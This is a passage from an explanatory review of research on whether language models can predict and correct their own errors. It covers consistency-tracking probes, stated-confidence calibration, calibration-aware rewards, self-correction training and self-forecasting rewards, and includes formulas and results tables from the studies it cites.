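H is the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options:

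H = −Σ p × log(p)

Each p is the probability of one option, and Σ adds up the results. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

If the model gives a probability of 0.94 to one wrong option on a four-option question and 0.02 to each of the others, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.02. The entropy H is about 0.293 and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.293 ÷ 1.386, or about 0.79.

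If the 0.94 falls on the right option instead, accuracy rises to 0.94 but consistency stays at 0.79, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is right. A forecast based on consistency would be close for this question but badly wrong for the other question.

### Eye diseases and easy multiplication

The researchers compared each model's forecasts with both quantities. These are the correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B:

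| Test questions | Forecast and accuracy | Forecast and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the forecasts followed the consistency of the model's answers more closely than their accuracy, although the training had rewarded only accuracy. The model forecast high accuracy for questions it nearly always got right, but also for many it nearly always got wrong. It never forecast an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. Its real accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

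On arithmetic, the forecasts followed accuracy almost perfectly. But the arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. It consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and on adding and subtracting one-digit numbers. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, their forecasts followed consistency again.

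The other models mostly showed the same pattern. The researchers measured how much each of 38,581 test questions differed in meaning from the most similar training questions. The more a question differed, the more closely the forecasts matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

The two skills also developed at different times. In science and medicine, the forecasts began to follow consistency early in training. Later they matched the model's accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly. This didn't carry over to new topics, apparently because the model had learned which of the training questions it got wrong.

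A model's consistency is easy to calculate from its final activations, just before they become an answer. The probe might have been reading it there, so the researchers retrained the models with the probe halfway through the layers. The forecasts became less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.55, but they still tracked consistency on the medical questions. On arithmetic, their close match with accuracy largely disappeared. Some information about how consistent the answer will be is therefore available well before the model produces the answer.

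Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a form of first-person self-knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer questions. The experiment included no such observer, so it doesn't test for privileged access. Even tracking consistency wouldn't count under Li's stricter definition, since an outsider could run the model several times and see whether the answer varies.

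### Why confident errors escape

Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth. Training text contains mistakes, and a model may learn a mistake as firmly as a fact. "Sydney" and "Paris" could then come from equally strong associations, with nothing in the model's state to mark one as false.

A monitor trained to flag inconsistent answers cannot catch errors that the model makes consistently. If 100 of a model's answers are wrong and the model would repeat 40 of those every time, the monitor can catch at most the other 60. It does no better than asking the question several times and distrusting answers that vary, although it takes less compute because it needs only one extra run.

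Confident errors seem to be common. Liu and colleagues cite Simhi and colleagues, who found high-certainty hallucinations across many models and tasks.

The experiments show only that one kind of training, on fairly small models, didn't find a sign of confident errors that worked on new topics. Confident errors may still be detectable, especially since the models had no chance to reason. A model that confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital may also have learned that the country's parliament is in Canberra, and if it wrote that down it could detect the conflict. But Liu and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models sometimes reinforce their errors when they reflect on them.

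People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in their judgments of what they had seen was more closely related to the consistency of those judgments than to their accuracy.

### Strengths and weaknesses that all models share

If a model learns to predict its accuracy as an outside observer would, training it on another model's results should work nearly as well as training it on its own. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this on three models that process images as well as text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own accuracy, then tested it on kinds of visual task left out of the training. They also trained each model on another model's results and compared the predictions.

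Models learned how accurate they were overall from their own results. Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its accuracy by 7.5 points when it learned from a weaker model's results instead, and a weak model that learned from a stronger model's results overestimated its accuracy by 7.6 points. But models learned no more from their own results than from another model's about which kinds of task were hard for them in particular.

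Most of what makes a task hard is the same for every model, so there was little left to learn about difficulties specific to one model. When the researchers compared pairs of tasks, the average accuracy of other models correctly predicted which task a model would do better on in 94% to 98% of pairs. This agrees with *Generalized Correctness Models*, which found that models had no consistent advantage in judging their own answers.

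### Stating confidence in words

A user would normally see a written confidence instead of a probe's output. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to state a number along with each answer. They built the training examples in three steps:

1. They asked the model each question ten times and noted its most common answer and how often it appeared.
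2. They looked up how often answers with that frequency were right. On a set of hard academic questions, for instance, an answer that appeared 8 times out of 10 might be right only 35% of the time.
3. They trained the model to give its most common answer with a confidence of 0.35, plus or minus a small random amount.

They then measured the calibration gap and the ranking score. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into groups by confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

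A model can have a calibration gap of zero without detecting any of its errors. This happens if it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and states 70% confidence for all of them, because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the right ones. The ranking score is therefore the better measure of error detection.

On school maths problems, training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's calibration gap from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its ranking score from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting gap is larger than a user would normally see, because the researchers had removed many questions that the model answered the same way every time, usually correctly.

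In an experiment that left out the second step, the model learned to report its raw consistency. Its ranking score stayed about the same, but its calibration gap on the maths problems rose from 0.04 to 0.37. The answer key had therefore corrected the scale of the model's reports without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. This is because the second step gives every answer with the same consistency the same target, whether or not the answer is right.

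### From one kind of self-assessment to another

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If models used the same internal estimate of their chances to make this choice and to state their confidence, training on either task should have improved both.

The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ranking scores for stated confidence in subjects that the training did not cover:

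| New subject | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training models to state their confidence also helped on new subjects, though the gains were much smaller than on the original subjects. On misconceptions, the calibration gap grew from 0.10 to 0.18. That subject is full of popular false beliefs, so a consistent answer may be a poor sign that the model is right.

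Training on either comparisons or stated confidence did not improve the other, so Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that models that had learned to predict individual answers learned almost nothing about their general tendencies.

Training on both tasks gave the best stated confidence in all three subjects, though it presumably also involved more examples, which could explain some of the gain. Llama's stated confidence improved too, but after training on both tasks it picked the question with the more consistent answer 66% of the time, compared with 69% after training on comparisons alone.

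None of this made the models more accurate. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. The researchers expected this because the training answers were the model's own most common answers, including the wrong ones.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Companies usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so training neither penalizes wild guesses nor rewards the model for indicating that it is guessing.

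Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence after each answer and changed the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The reward works out as follows:

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

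Damani and colleagues prove that the model can't increase its reward by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, even though such an answer is perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p. The average penalty is then p(1 − p), so the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That is highest for the answer most likely to be right, and it is 0 for the absurd answer. Earlier methods that rewarded only accurate confidence did not discourage such answers.

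The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from about two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| | Ordinary reward | Reward for accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
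| Calibration gap, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Ranking score, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration gap, other questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Ranking score, other questions | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration gap equaled the share of wrong answers, so the model's stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer. The new reward largely fixed this on familiar questions and halved the gap on unfamiliar ones.

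The training hardly changed the number of false answers. On the familiar questions, the model was wrong 37.9% of the time, compared with 37.0% under the ordinary reward. If a hallucination is a confident false statement, the training reduced hallucinations by lowering the model's confidence. A user who ignores the stated confidence would read about as many false statements as before. An application could withhold low-confidence answers, but at a ranking score of 0.69 it would also withhold many correct ones.

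Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times, then took a vote in which each answer was weighted by the model's stated confidence. This made fewer errors than an ordinary majority vote across the seven sets of questions.

It is less clear that a model judges its own answers better than another model would. When the researchers trained the model on maths, its stated confidence had a ranking score of 0.67. A second model, trained to judge solutions written by the version trained with the ordinary reward, scored 0.78. The first model also reached 0.78 after a warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy in other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

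The trained model's confidence estimates could also be inconsistent. If it gives different answers to a question on different attempts and only one can be right, its confidence in those answers should add up to no more than 100%. On unfamiliar questions, the total was often higher.

### Spoiling right answers

A model that suspects an error still has to fix it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

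The reviews failed because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they did the reverse. When a model is already accurate, even occasional changes of this kind can outnumber its corrections. If 955 of 1,000 answers are right, changing 5% of them to wrong answers adds about 48 errors, more than the 45 it could have fixed.

When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop self-correction as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Earlier studies had reported successful self-correction under this condition, but no answer key is available in real use. Without the key, the model had no reliable way to determine when to leave an answer alone.

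A simple majority vote among nine separate GPT-3.5 responses scored 88.2% on the maths problems, compared with 83.0% for a debate among copies of the model that also produced nine responses in total.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) then showed that models could learn to avoid this damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of corrections had not worked well. The models learned to leave the second attempt almost unchanged, or to fix an earlier version's mistakes instead of their current ones. The second failure resembles the problem of stale labels in training a model to describe itself.

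Their method, SCoRe, first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to its original form, so that the two don't become copies of each other. It then trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (second attempt's score − first attempt's score)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for leaving the answer unchanged.

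The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths, as shares of all the problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Right on the second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Right answers spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 4.6% | 5.8% |

Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from its first attempt to its second. After training, it rose by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. On programming problems, a similar Gemini model did learn to fix more wrong answers, from 7.9% of all problems to 15.2%.

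### Correcting an error without finding it

The models in those two studies are old. Reasoning models now check their work before they answer, which could make separate reviews unnecessary. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models and found that training models to reason at length made them correct themselves and express uncertainty more often. But other habits were more closely associated with right answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best signs that an answer was right, while expressions of uncertainty often had no relation to correctness, or a negative one. A negative relation would be expected if models express more doubt about harder questions. Still, a model that often stops to check itself isn't necessarily more reliable.

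Detecting an error and correcting it may also be largely separate skills. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct an error it hasn't detected because a request to revise gives it another chance to solve the problem. After several rounds of revision, the Claude model corrected 60.8% of its errors.

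These percentages cover only answers that were initially wrong. GPT-3.5 might have detected so many errors by flagging nearly every answer, and repeated revision might have turned correct answers into wrong ones, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

The study's most surprising result was that models corrected fewer errors when they were given their own answer about where the error was as a hint. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. If the models often named the wrong step, the hint would have drawn their attention away from the real mistake. The trained explanations in the CHIVE experiments misled the strongest readers in a similar way.

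The strongest model in the study, from DeepSeek, had an accuracy of 94% and corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. A strong model gets the easy problems right the first time, so its errors are probably harder to fix.

### Self-assessment as extra training

Some researchers use self-assessment during training to try to improve a model's answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternated between training models to solve maths problems and training them to judge their own solutions. This raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 20.2% to 22.7% across six tests, and accuracy also rose for most of the other models and tests. Part of the benefit may come from extra practice at maths, since a model has to understand a solution to judge it.

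Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, come closest to a direct comparison of error rates with and without training in self-description. They trained Qwen3 models on maths in the ordinary way, with 16 attempts per problem. A second version of each model also had to forecast three things about its attempts:

- What share would succeed?
- How long would a successful attempt be?
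- Which mathematical concepts would it use?

The reward for the first forecast falls quickly as the error grows:

reward = 0.01^|forecast share − actual share|

If a model forecasts a 65% success rate and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, the reward is 0.01 to the power of 0.15, or about 0.5. The second forecast earns a reward if it falls between the shortest and longest lengths of the successful attempts. The third earns more for concepts that appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones.

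The table gives the average accuracy on six maths tests:

| Model | Ordinary training | With self-forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8% | 60.6% |

The share of wrong answers fell by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Forecasts made up about 15% of the text that the models generated in training, but the self-forecasting version was still ahead of the ordinary version after equal training time. The self-forecasting version's predictions also came down to match its real success rate, while the ordinary version kept predicting that more than 80% of its attempts would succeed.

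Kim and colleagues show that accuracy rose along with the quality of the forecasts. They conclude that better self-awareness directly improves performance, but this correlation doesn't establish that one caused the other.

The forecast about concepts offers another explanation. Its reward depends on which solutions were right, so the model learns which methods work on which problems, which is knowledge of maths. In one experiment, the researchers gave the ordinary 8B model hints made up of concepts that the self-forecasting version had named. By their figures, this raised the ordinary model's average from 51.2% to about 54.1%, more than half of the full gain. They chose concepts that had earned high rewards, so the hints may have been better than the self-forecasting model's typical forecasts.

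The size of the gain also depends on details of the training. When the researchers changed the 0.01 in the reward to 0.005, the 4B model averaged 43.7%, hardly better than with ordinary training. With a different reinforcement learning method, the 8B model gained only 1.7 points.

### The missing comparison

The models in these experiments learned to report how likely they were to succeed. Kim and colleagues' models also learned to report how long they would take and which concepts they would use. None learned to report what their activations represented or what had caused a particular answer. Nobody appears to have trained a model to do this and then tested whether it catches more of its own errors than the same model without the training, so Li's forecast that such models could monitor themselves in real time remains untested.

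Guo and colleagues trained models to explain the effects of hints and then tested the models' general abilities, but they did not ask the models to look for errors in their own answers.

Kim and colleagues' experiment could be extended to test whether the benefit comes from self-description or from extra practice. A third version of each model would be trained for the same time to forecast a different model's success rates, lengths and concepts. If it improved as much as the version that forecast its own, the benefit would come from learning to judge maths problems, not from learning about itself.
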